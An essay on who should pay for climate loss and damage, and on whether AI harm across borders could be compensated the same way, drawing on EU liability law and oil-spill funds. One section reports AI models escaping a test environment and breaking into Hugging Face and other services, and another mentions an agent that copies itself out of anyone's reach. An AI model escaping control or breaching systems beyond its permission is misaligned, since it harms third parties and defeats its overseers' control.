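Whether payment without liability is fair depends on who, if anyone, has a moral duty to pay for climate damage. If nobody owed Nepal compensation, the $20 million set aside for it is a generous gift, but if other countries did, it is a small part of a debt they deny. Philosophers have mostly debated three answers to who should pay: those who caused the harm, those who benefited from the emissions, and those who can best afford it.

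### Those who caused the harm

Under the *polluter pays principle*, emitters pay for the damage in proportion to their emissions, much as a customer pays for a vase they break in a shop. The OECD proposed the principle for pollution costs in 1974, as Mintz-Woo notes in *Compensation Duties*, a survey of the debate.

The standard objection is *excusable ignorance*. A mill owner who burned coal in 1880 could not have known that doing so would help to flood a valley in Asia, and it seems unfair to charge people for harm they could not foresee. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, considers several replies and finds most of them incomplete:

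- *Everyone has known since about 1990.* This is true, but it leaves out earlier emissions, which are roughly half of the total.
- *Emitters should have been careful once they had reason to suspect harm.* This reaches further back. But someone who ignores a suspicion should presumably pay less than someone who ignores a known fact, and Caney sees no obvious way to say how much less.
- *Emitters carried on after they learned the truth, so earlier knowledge would have changed nothing.* Caney thinks it unfair to treat people as wrongdoers because of what they would have done.
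- *Ignorance is no excuse, as under strict liability.* Caney thinks this neglects the person who has to pay. Suppose that by treading on a certain spot you harmed someone on the other side of the world, and had no way of knowing it. A bill for the damage would seem unreasonable.

The bill seems more reasonable if you also gained from treading there. Caney therefore concludes that ignorant emitters should pay, but only up to what they gained. If the mill owner's emissions did $8 million of damage and earned him $3 million, he owes $3 million, and someone else has to cover the other $5 million.

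García-Portela (2020), in *Moral Responsibility for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, doubts that emitters' ignorance of climate change ended suddenly in 1990. The chemist Svante Arrhenius described the greenhouse effect of industrial emissions in 1896, and President Lyndon Johnson warned Congress about carbon dioxide in 1965. Emitters had reasons for and against continuing, and they chose to continue, perhaps rightly. She argues that the people they harmed can still ask them to justify that choice. On her view, even emitters with a good excuse owe symbolic reparation, such as an apology, whether or not they also owe money.

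Another difficulty is that early emitters, such as the mill owner, are dead. The usual reply is that the debtor is a state or a company, which outlives its members. Governments, for example, repay bonds that their predecessors issued, although few of today's taxpayers voted for them. Mintz-Woo reports the counterargument that a state's duties ultimately rest on the duties of individuals, which end when those individuals die. The problem is smaller than it sounds, because emissions have grown so fast that many of the people responsible are still alive. Caney cites data showing that half of all the carbon released from fossil fuels and cement since 1751 dates from after the mid-1970s.

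### Those who benefited

Under the *beneficiary pays principle*, whoever gained from the emissions pays, even if the emitters were other people who are now dead. A young Belgian who has never owned a car still benefits from hospitals and railways built when the economy ran on coal.

But the Belgian never asked for these benefits and could not have refused them. Some philosophers add that making people give up advantages that shape their whole lives may demand too much. The best reply is that being asked to pay under this principle does not imply wrongdoing. Someone who learns that part of an inheritance was stolen from a neighbour should return it, even though the heir did nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* points out that emitters who profited might be no worse off after paying than if the emissions had never happened.

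The inheritance is an easier case, however, because the heir can identify the stolen money. Mintz-Woo traces an oil company's profits to its shareholders and janitors, and then to the shops where they spend their wages, until almost everyone counts as a beneficiary. One defender of the principle accepts this and would treat everyone in the industrialised countries as a beneficiary, but those are largely the countries that would pay as polluters anyway.

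García-Portela (2022) argues in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice* that charging those who benefited from emissions, instead of the polluters, solves less than its supporters assume. Beneficiaries can still dispute whether emissions caused a particular flood. Like emitters who didn't know their emissions were harmful, they can also object that the bill is unfair because nobody could have foreseen it.

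### Those who can afford it

Under the *ability to pay principle*, richer people and countries pay more, whatever the cause of the damage. Caney applies it to harm that the polluter principle cannot assign. This includes damage from dead people's emissions, from natural changes in the climate, and from emissions that poor people needed to live decently.

A rich country that kept its emissions low may ask why it should pay for something that is not its fault. Caney answers that someone blameless will bear the cost either way. If the rich do not pay, the poor or the victims will bear it, and they are no more at fault and less able to afford it. He would still ask more of people whose wealth came from high emissions, since they cannot argue that they acquired it justly.

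Mintz-Woo raises the harder objection that being able to pay for something does not show that one ought to. Even if the rich have a duty to help, they might do more good by spending the money on global poverty or cheap medical treatment than on climate damage. A donor moved only by need would therefore have no particular reason to give to a climate fund, so that reason has to come partly from history.

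The three principles give different answers for China, which is a large emitter with a much smaller share of historic benefits per person, and for rich countries with low emissions. All three require payment from most of the older industrial states, which caused much of the damage, profited from it and can afford to pay.

### What the bargain denies the victims

The main moral complaint is that, if rich countries have a duty to pay, payment without liability turns the victims' right into a gift. People who are owed money can demand it and need not be grateful, whereas people seeking a gift have to ask, compete with other applicants and avoid giving offence. Nepal's foreign minister, for example, stopped speaking of compensation within days, after the word caused trouble. Dhingra calls on activists to reject charity "doled out at the whim and fancy of colonizing countries" and demand reparations.

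The payer also decides the amount, which depends on donor governments' budgets rather than the size of the flood. Yaguma and colleagues make consistent contributions the first of their four principles for an effective fund, because a government cannot plan reconstruction around money that may not come.

The lack of any acknowledgement of wrong matters most for losses that money cannot replace. *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage* (Page and Heyward, 2016) argues that compensation should make victims "whole again", and distinguishes losses of means from losses of ends. A farmer who loses livestock in a storm has lost a means of living, which money can replace. Inuit groups told an international human rights body in 2005 that hunting caribou was part of their culture as well as a source of food, and buying meat would replace only the food. For the loss of an ancestral burial site,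 Page and Heyward think compensation may have to include "satisfaction", such as a public apology or a memorial. Donors who pay without liability can replace the livestock, but they withhold the apology, which may be the most useful remedy they could offer for the burial site.

A government can admit its part in the problem without accepting liability. President Obama told the Paris conference in 2015 that the United States recognised its role in creating climate change and that "we embrace our responsibility to do something about it". During the same two-week conference, his negotiators made sure that nobody could use this responsibility as the basis for a claim. Such an admission is worth something to the victims, but they cannot hold the government to it.

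### Whether the payer still has a reason to prevent harm

Lok (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of Climate Reparations* that reparations should prevent future harm as well as remedy past wrongs. Liability can do this by making carelessness more expensive. Economists expect emitters who do not pay for the damage they cause to emit more than is best for everyone overall.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an industry in a source state has a 10 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage abroad. The expected damage, or the average over many years, is $100 million a year. A precaution that costs $30 million a year would reduce the chance to 2 percent and the expected damage to $20 million a year. Suppose also that the source state's government cares only about its own budget.

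| Cost per year | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage abroad | $100 million | $20 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $30 million |
| Total for everyone | $100 million | $50 million |
| Source state's cost if it pays all the damage | $100 million | $50 million |
| Source state's cost if it gives a fixed $10 million | $10 million | $40 million |

A state that expects to pay for all the damage saves $50 million a year by taking the precaution, which costs $30 million a year. If the state gives a fixed sum instead, it saves that $30 million by skipping the precaution, and the foreign victims bear $90 million a year in expected losses, most of which the precaution would have prevented.

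Making the state pay only when it has been careless would also work. A careful state would spend $30 million on the precaution and owe nothing more, while a careless one would expect to pay $100 million. The victims would bear the remaining $20 million.

These results assume the victims can collect. Suppose they succeed only one time in five. The state then expects to pay $20 million in compensation if it skips the precaution. Taking the precaution brings its expected bill to $34 million, $30 million for the precaution and $4 million in compensation, so being careless is cheaper. The precaution saves the state money only if victims collect more than 37.5 percent of the time. No state has yet paid another for climate damage, so the right to compensation currently gives governments little more incentive than the Fund does. The bargain can still do harm if it reduces the pressure to make that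 right enforceable.

Lawsuits can affect behaviour even when they fail. Düvel and García-Portela, in *The ethics of climate change loss and damage*, note that companies have to consider damage to their reputation as well as the risk of losing in court. But no rule about payment can change emissions from 1970, so the incentive argument only supports making states liable for what they do from now on. Compensation for old emissions has to be justified by one of the three principles above.

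The incentive also does not require anyone to admit guilt. If a fund charged the source state for its expected damage each year, the state would pay $100 million without the precaution and $20 million with it, as under full liability. Mintz-Woo and Leroux (2021), in *What do climate change winners owe, and to whom?*, defend a principle of this kind. They treat emissions as wrong only when the emitter does not pay for their effects. Governments could therefore keep the no-liability clause and restore the incentive by tying contributions to damage, but they could no longer choose how much to contribute.

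### What speaks for the bargain

The most practical argument for the bargain is that victims get help without spending years proving their case. Düvel and García-Portela point out that people in poor countries often cannot afford to sue, so those who most need compensation may be the least likely to win it. Wallimann-Helmer (2023) argues in *Resilience and Nonideal Justice in Climate Loss and Damage Governance* that this would remain true even if every court accepted climate claims, because lawsuits help only those who bring them.

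A fund that pays according to need also does not have to separate natural disasters from human-caused ones. In the flood example, climate change accounts for 40 percent of the damage, so even a perfect system of liability would leave the flooded state with $600 million in losses. Caney finds it implausible that victims of natural changes in the climate have no claim to protection, since a flood does the same damage to their lives whatever its cause. The Fund still requires a link to climate, however. Dhingra observes that an earthquake in Haiti would not qualify, although colonial rule did much to make the country so vulnerable. García-Portela thinks that if the link were removed altogether, the fund would no longer address the specific injustice of climate change.

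Payment without liability also spares poor countries from owing compensation for their own emissions. Suppose the flooded state produces 0.5 percent of world emissions and every emitter must pay its share of all climate damage. Developing countries may soon lose about $400 billion a year, so the flooded state would owe $2 billion a year, five times the climate damage from its own flood.

A liability rule could exempt such countries. Caney would not charge people for emissions they need for a decent life, and the International Court of Justice expects more of states that can do more. But the exemption is hard to limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rich countries could claim the same excuse for what they emitted when they were poor. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that Caney asks too little of poor emitters, even for costs they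 created, and does not separate easily avoided emissions from those that are hard to avoid. With a voluntary fund, no one has to decide which countries to exempt.

Finally, some money is better than a right that nobody can enforce. Page and Heyward favour compensation in principle, but they judge solidarity-based funding the most feasible way to provide it within the climate talks, because so many developed states refuse to discuss liability. They would give up making perpetrators pay so that victims can be fully compensated.

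These arguments support a fund that pays without proof of fault, but only the last one supports letting donors choose how much to give. Wallimann-Helmer, who makes one of the fullest cases for solidarity, thinks victims are *entitled* to enough support to recover quickly from climate disasters, and that this can cost more than compensation. If a flood destroys a $2,000 shack on a riverbank, compensation pays for another $2,000 shack, but resilience might require a $10,000 house on higher ground. By that standard, a fund that can offer 12 percent of what governments request provides far too little.

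The moral defence of letting donors choose how much to pay depends on the prediction that they would otherwise have paid less or nothing. Thirty years of refusals make that prediction credible, and a government with flooded towns has good reason to accept what is offered. But an offer can be unfair even when it is wise to accept, as when a debtor offers a tenth of what he owes and threatens to pay nothing otherwise.

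### Whether accepting the money gives up the claim

The exclusion clause and the Fund's rules leave other legal claims intact, but they do not settle whether anyone has waived a moral claim. A waiver is normally morally binding only if the person holds the claim, understands what they are giving up, is free to refuse, and makes the decision clear.

Suppose a driver knocks down a cyclist and hands her $100, saying it is a gift and he accepts no blame. If she takes it, she has not agreed to pay her own hospital bill. The driver cannot claim both that the money was not compensation and that it settled her claim to compensation. Likewise, the more firmly donors to the Fund insist that their money is not compensation, the harder it is for them to argue that it paid off a debt.

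The cyclist takes on some obligations by accepting the $100. She should not present it as a confession, because she knew the terms on which he gave it. If it paid part of her hospital bill, he can fairly ask to have it deducted from any later award. Countries that accept money from the Fund plausibly have the same obligations to its donors.

The harmed countries also never said they wanted to give up their claims. Burkett writes that many supporters of loss and damage did not want to rule out compensation for harm that nobody could avoid or insure against, and several island states said so formally when they joined the treaties. Even an explicit waiver would carry little moral weight if a government signed it in the week after a disaster, with thousands of people missing and no other source of money, though one signed in calm negotiations years earlier would carry more.

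Such a waiver would still cover only claims the government had the authority to give up. Governments regularly settle disputes on behalf of their citizens, and few disputes between states would end if they could not. A state can reasonably accept a low price for its own ruined bridges. But the families of the 300 people who died in the flood have their own claims, and a settlement binds them morally only if the government represented them and passed on a fair share. If the government spends the donors' $90 million on a port, the families' claims remain unsettled. A national government is in an even worse position to trade away the burial grounds or hunting culture of a minority whose way of life it does not share.

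People not yet born cannot authorise anyone to settle their claims. A government that does so is closest to a guardian who settles a lawsuit for a child, which is acceptable if the settlement serves the child and not the guardian. A government would fail this test if it took money for roads today and in return gave up all claims for land lost to the sea in 2090. It might pass if it put the money into a fund for the people who will have to move.

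Some philosophers doubt that people in 2090 will have any claim to lose. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so different people would have been born under a different climate policy. Those alive in 2090 could then hardly say that our emissions made them worse off, since they would not exist without those emissions. This *non-identity problem* has less force against claims over later conduct. If a government fails to regulate an industry in 2085 and a flood follows in 2090, nearly all the victims will have been alive when the failure began, and no government in 2026 had their permission to forgive it.

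## Law and proposals on compensation for AI harm across borders

As of early December 2026, no treaty sets out who must pay when an AI system harms people in another country. Victims have to claim compensation under national law, usually from a company, and their governments have to rely on general international law.

Suppose an American company's AI system fails and shuts down a hospital in Portugal. Patients suffer injuries worth €6 million, the hospital loses €40 million in income and repair costs, and the government spends €4 million moving patients elsewhere. (These numbers are also invented.) The patients, the hospital and the government have very different claims.

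### The European Union's product liability rules

The patients will soon have the strongest claim. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software counts as a product, and a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The rules apply only to products that reach the EU market, or are first used there commercially, after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under national laws based on a 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether those laws cover software.

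The new rules help patients in several ways:

- *Defendants in Europe.* If the manufacturer is outside the EU, patients can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative.
- *Evidence.* A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- *Complex technology.* Patients normally have to prove the defect and its link to the injury. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, they only need to show that both are likely, and the company can then try to prove otherwise.
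- *Contracts.* The company cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability.

The hospital and the government get much less because only individuals, or those who have taken over their claims, such as insurers, can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, but excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for any professional purpose. The patients can therefore seek their €6 million, while the other €44 million depends on other national laws, which may require claimants to prove that the company was at fault.

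A manufacturer can escape liability, even to patients, if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI because developers cannot fully predict how their systems will behave. But a company that still controls and updates a model also has to keep up with what scientists learn after the model is released.

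A manufacturer is also not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. If an American lab were testing an unreleased model and the model wiped the data on a family's computer in Lisbon, the lab could therefore owe nothing under these rules.

If nobody who is liable can pay, a member state may, but does not have to, compensate the victims through a national scheme, "preferably not funded by public revenue".

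### The withdrawn AI liability directive

The hospital might have gained more from a separate AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have made it easier for businesses, as well as individuals, to prove fault. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

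In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring it back. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new act that also covers development and testing, which would protect the family in Lisbon. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act.

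The AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and sell AI. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from the largest developers and fine them, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an NGO, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). A fine may make a company more careful, but it does not compensate the hospital.

### Suing in the company's home country

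The hospital could instead sue in the United States. In California, since 1 January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (Civil Code section 1714.46, quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The hospital would still need a legal basis for its claim, such as negligence.

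American lawmakers and scholars have proposed stricter rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill in October 2026 that would make companies liable when their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) hack into other people's systems, according to Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, would extend to advanced AI the strict liability that American law already imposes on unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies to compete with their own customers. Liability for autonomous AI is still an open question, as Anthropic itself has warned, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability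 Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

A foreign claimant also faces obstacles that a Californian hospital would not. American judges can dismiss a case they think belongs in the country where the harm occurred. If they keep it, they have to decide which country's law applies. A Portuguese hospital could avoid both problems by suing at home, but if the company has no assets there, an American court would have to agree to enforce the judgment.

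*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead. Even if he had won in Australia, he might have gained little, because the SPEECH Act, a 2010 American law, bars US courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free speech protections.

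Victims also have to know whom to sue. Lopez describes a hypothetical agent that controls its own money and copies itself to a rented server, so nobody can trace it to an owner. Nobody has yet documented such an agent, but Lopez argues that no current technology prevents one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. Both companies are American, so Hugging Face faced none of the obstacles that a foreign victim would face in claiming compensation.

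According to Porcaro, the models also breached several other services. The stolen data consisted of answers to a cybersecurity test, and Porcaro describes it as fairly benign.

OpenAI did not warn Hugging Face. Porcaro, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and disclosed the other breaches a week later, after more press reports. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but refused to give details. A small foreign company with less technical skill than Hugging Face might never have found out who had broken in.

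Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, decided not to sue OpenAI. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models did. It is unclear whether OpenAI provided the computing power.

Others did sue OpenAI. A legal nonprofit asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, in a case that OpenAI calls meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's attorney general wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A court order to prevent future hacks would not compensate Hugging Face for this one, and any profits OpenAI gives up would not automatically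 go to Hugging Face.

### A claim against the source state

Portugal's government could try to recover its €4 million by arguing that the United States had failed to regulate the company. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 that states are legally responsible for such failures, but it was discussing greenhouse gases, so Portugal would need a broader rule for a case involving a hospital.

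A state seeking compensation might cite the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory against the rights of other states. "Knowingly" is a difficult test for AI accidents because even the company running the models may not know about them at first. In the Hugging Face case, the company did not know for nearly a week.

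Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a duty to regulate AI, but they rely on human rights law instead of the customary duty to prevent harm. They are concerned with the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. Their argument has five steps:

1. Many AI experts think that this could happen, although they disagree about how likely it is.
2. Under the *precautionary principle*, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. The principle comes from environmental law, but Druzin and colleagues argue that it now applies to other dangers too.
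3. The right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats. The threat need not be imminent or come from a human being. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, has applied this duty to natural disasters.
4. The duty extends to people abroad. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that a state can be responsible for significant harm to people elsewhere if the activity that caused it began on its territory.
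5. Human rights treaties do not bind companies directly, so governments must license and supervise dangerous work. If a violation occurs, the state must ensure that victims get redress.

The second step is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that a World Trade Organization panel found no authoritative ruling making precaution a general principle of international law, and that some scholars limit the principle to the environment. The third step has much better support, and could justify a duty to regulate without the second step if the threat is foreseeable enough.

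Human rights law has a practical advantage because individuals can complain to some of its courts and committees without waiting for their government to act. But this is least useful against the United States and China, which build the most capable AI. The United States has ratified the main global treaty on civil rights but not the protocol that lets individuals complain to the treaty's committee, and China has not ratified the treaty.

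The argument also supports regulation better than compensation, since nobody would be left to claim it if AI killed everyone. Druzin and colleagues point out that smaller attacks would still trigger duties to investigate and punish, but the right to life would be little help to a hospital that had lost only income. Portugal would also need a court with authority over the United States.

### Compensation schemes that could serve as models

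Tran focuses on how victims could be compensated. Most research on responsible AI, Tran argues, concerns preventing harm, and most work on liability stops at national borders. Yet AI harm often has no single location. A company in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an American model that anyone can download. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients can probably sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is also responsible. The same flaw can spread to every other product built on that model, and the model's errors can enter the data that other developers use to train new models.

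Tran borrows a classification from the political scientist Louis Pauly, which sorts risks by how complicated they are and how quickly someone has to respond:

| Type of risk | Familiar example | AI example | Who deals with the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and fast | Damage to one person's property | Financial loss from a chatbot's false answer | Private insurers |
| Simple and slow | A nuclear reactor accident | None given | Insurers, with states behind them |
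| Complex and fast | A global financial crisis | An attack on critical infrastructure | Governments and international institutions |
| Complex and slow | Environmental decline | Gradual loss of reliable information | Often nobody in particular |

AI causes several types of harm at once, so Tran doubts that any one scheme could cover them all. Insurers such as Lloyd's already sell some cover for AI errors. But insurance markets are weak in many poorer countries, so victims there could go uncompensated for an accident that an insurer would cover in London.

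The closest model for compensating individual victims is the no-fault programme that Covax, the international vaccine scheme, set up for Covid-19 vaccines. People with serious side effects did not have to prove that anyone was careless, and the programme covered countries with weak courts and conflict zones. Manufacturers gained protection from lawsuits in dozens of countries, which helped them supply vaccines quickly.

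Tran sees a problem with using public money to compensate for AI harm, as governments did for vaccine injuries. Governments had good reason to help pay for those injuries because vaccination protected everyone. AI companies mostly pursue their own profit, so a public fund could make taxpayers cover the losses while shareholders keep the profits. It could also make companies less careful. Tran finds public money easier to justify where a government runs the AI system or works closely with its developer.

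Tran cites the International Monetary Fund as an example of states acting together quickly in a crisis. This comparison is looser because the IMF lends to governments, which must repay the money. It is a model for organising a rescue, but not for compensating anyone. Tran also examines the nuclear liability conventions, which AOSIS drew on in 1991, but discusses environmental treaties only in passing.

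From these schemes Tran draws four possible elements of a system for AI and concedes a serious obstacle to each:

- *Strict liability* spares victims from proving a mistake inside an opaque system, and rewards prevention. But a developer cannot prevent what it cannot predict, and the fear of claims might slow a valuable industry.
- *Channelling* sends all claims to one designated party, so that victims need not work out which of several companies was responsible. That party may not be able to pay, and a careless company elsewhere in the chain may escape blame.
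- *Collective funds* can pay for harm that is slow, widespread or hard to trace. Someone has to put in enough money, and taxpayers may end up subsidising private profits.
- *Pooled insurance* spreads a very large loss over many countries. Governments with small AI industries may not want to insure the risks of larger ones, and the United States and China are rivals.

Suppose the medical chatbot causes $50 million of harm, the local company has $2 million and the American developer has billions. If the rules channel claims to the local company, victims recover 4 percent of their losses. Victims can recover everything if claims go to the developer, but the developer then pays for a medical product that it neither designed nor tested. Compulsory insurance for the local company would help if it could afford the premiums. Tran considers it nearly impossible in practice to choose which company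 should face the claims, because so many contribute to one system.

Tran's case against public money is less convincing for disasters. Tran argues that the case for state backing is weaker for AI incidents because slow government action may do less damage than in a pandemic. But Tran also warns of AI accidents too large for any single state to handle. Private insurance would probably run out after such an accident, and victims would need governments to pay whether or not the companies deserved the help.

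Tran expects a workable system to combine all four elements but does not design one, citing political and economic barriers to a binding agreement. The survey therefore leaves open who would contribute, how much, and which accidents would count as AI incidents.

### What governments are negotiating

Governments have concentrated on preventing harm, but the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first binding treaty on the technology's risks, also covers remedies. Its Article 14 requires member states to provide effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, but only as far as their existing obligations require. The article would therefore give Portugal no new claim against the United States.

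The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither step requires a company to compensate a foreign hospital harmed by its AI.

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which has no agreed text yet. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Disclosure could help victims even without a rule on compensation, because they need to know about a break-in before they can claim for it.

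The United Nations created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. It covers the gap between rich and poor countries in AI skills and equipment, and the Secretary-General has set out options for voluntary funding to narrow that gap. The dialogue also covers accountability, so a government could raise the issue of compensation there.

### Sharing gains and paying for harm

Money to help poorer countries use AI shares the technology's benefits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed a larger version, in which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Unlike compensation, these payments would be based on the company's profits rather than the victim's losses.

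Suppose a benefit-sharing fund gives Portugal €10 million a year. Portugal receives the same sum whether or not the hospital fails, and the company gains nothing by preventing the failure. Contributions would depend on a company's profits rather than the harm it caused, so a company that caused a disaster but made no profit would contribute nothing.

The same resource can be given as compensation or as a shared benefit. Computing power is a typical benefit to share with countries that lack it, but Delangue asked for it because OpenAI's models had broken into his company's systems.

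## Would AI compensation be negotiated the same way?

Suppose an AI system built in the United States or China does serious damage in several poorer countries, and their governments ask for compensation. If the talks went as the climate talks did, the country where the system was built would offer money or cheaper access to AI, insist on a written statement that the offer involved no liability, and decide for itself how much to give.

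Published work supports parts of this prediction. Tran argues that competition between the United States and China could lead governments to leave the cost of AI accidents with foreign victims, and would make an agreement on liability or insurance hard to negotiate. *The Windfall Clause* proposed sharing AI profits without tying the payments to harm. Druzin and colleagues argue that source states are legally responsible when AI threatens lives abroad, which gives those states a reason to want a no-liability clause. But Tran does not discuss the climate fund, and both the forecast about AI based on the fund's history and the comparison of conditions below are inferences.

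### The conditions behind the climate bargain

Five conditions helped to produce payment without liability for climate damage:

- Developed countries faced claims with no upper limit.
- Each loss had many causes, so claimants could rarely tie it to one payer.
- A few rich governments would have paid most of the bill, and the consensus rule let any of them block a text.
- Many of the countries with the most to claim were small, poor or dependent on those governments for aid.
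- Much of the carbon dioxide was already in the air, so no payer could reduce its bill for the past by behaving better.

AI can cause harm in two ways. In a traceable incident, a particular system fails at a particular time, as when the Portuguese hospital shuts down. Diffuse harm builds up from the work of many companies, for example when call centres lose business to chatbots or false text makes reliable information harder to find.

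| Condition | Traceable AI incident | Diffuse AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| No upper limit on claims | Partly | Yes |
| Many causes | Usually not, if records survive | Yes |
| Few payers, able to block | Yes | Yes |
| Weak claimants | Depends on where it happens | Often |
| Harm already done | Mostly not | Only in part, but it accumulates |

A hospital's losses stop growing once its systems work again, whereas the sea will keep rising for centuries. But thousands of hospitals may use the same AI model, and a flaw in it could shut them all down in the same week. If 10,000 hospitals each lost €50 million, their losses would total €500 billion. Insurers limit how much they pay per incident for this reason, and a treaty could do the same.

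Diffuse harm has no natural unit for compensation. Suppose chatbots eliminated 200,000 call-centre jobs in a country, each paying $5,000 a year. The lost wages would come to $1 billion a year, and nobody could say when the claims should end. The country's legal position would also be weaker than a flooded state's, because companies do not normally owe compensation for winning customers from a competitor. Its government would have to appeal to solidarity from the start.

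The causes of an AI incident are easier to establish than those of climate damage, because investigators can trace a break-in with server logs and don't need a climate model. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence pointed to one company within a week. Tracing is much harder if someone ran a downloaded copy of a model on rented computers.

The condition that fits AI best is that a few payers can block a deal. Every country emits greenhouse gases, but two countries build most of the leading AI systems. In 2022 the European Union dropped its opposition to the climate fund, and the United States followed about a day later. AI claimants have no third large payer to win over.

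An AI accident could harm Germany or Japan as easily as Nepal, so some claimants would be rich countries with strong courts and large markets. Most of the accidents a treaty would cover have also not happened yet, so companies can still reduce what they will owe by being careful. A government that accepted liability for historic emissions could not have done this, because the emissions had already occurred.

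The climate bargain therefore looks like a reasonable guide to diffuse AI harm and a poor one to traceable incidents.

### Companies, markets and rival source states

The island states mostly asked governments to pay, and finance ministries resisted. AI claimants could ask a handful of companies with large assets and access to insurers to pay. A government can accept strict liability on behalf of such companies without risking much of its own budget, though the companies will lobby against it.

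Harmed countries can also withhold more than they could in the climate talks. An island can require companies to carry insurance before they sell AI there, though it cannot keep carbon dioxide from crossing its border. The European Union already lets injured people claim compensation from importers of defective software. Some countries also control supplies. Chipmakers need machines from one Dutch company, ASML, to make the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips.

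The power to withhold supplies or close a market has limits. The Netherlands and Taiwan rely on the United States for security and would hesitate to withhold supplies over compensation. Nepal has no such machines and only a small market, so it would need to act with larger countries. Threatening to close the market also does little against an AI agent that breaks into computer systems from abroad, since nobody in the country bought it.

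The source states could also be victims of AI accidents. A Chinese system could disable an American bank, or the reverse. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position when they joined the space liability convention of 1972, since each was launching objects that might fall on the other. After its satellite Cosmos 954 crashed in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed.

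Rival powers can accept liability when each might be the victim, as they did for damage caused by satellites. They may find this harder with AI. A satellite's owner can be identified from its fragments, but a government that pays for a break-in by one of its country's AI models may have to reveal how those models work and persuade a rival that the attack was an accident.

### Oil spills

The tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and caused a huge oil spill. Tanker owners and oil companies responded with voluntary compensation agreements. They meant these as a stopgap until enough governments joined a treaty, but ended them only in 1997, by which time the treaties had largely replaced them.

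The system now has three layers, which IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025) describes:

1. The tanker's owner pays without proof of fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. The highest limit is about $119 million. Owners of tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.
2. If that is not enough, an international fund raises the total to about $270 million per spill. Its money comes from a compulsory levy on everyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member state in a year.
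3. A supplementary fund, which 33 states have joined, raises the total to about $997 million. No spill had needed it by April 2025.

Suppose a tanker of 100,000 tons causes $400 million of damage. The owner's liability is capped at about $86 million, and the second layer adds $184 million. The supplementary fund pays the remaining $130 million if the affected country is a member; otherwise the victims bear that loss.

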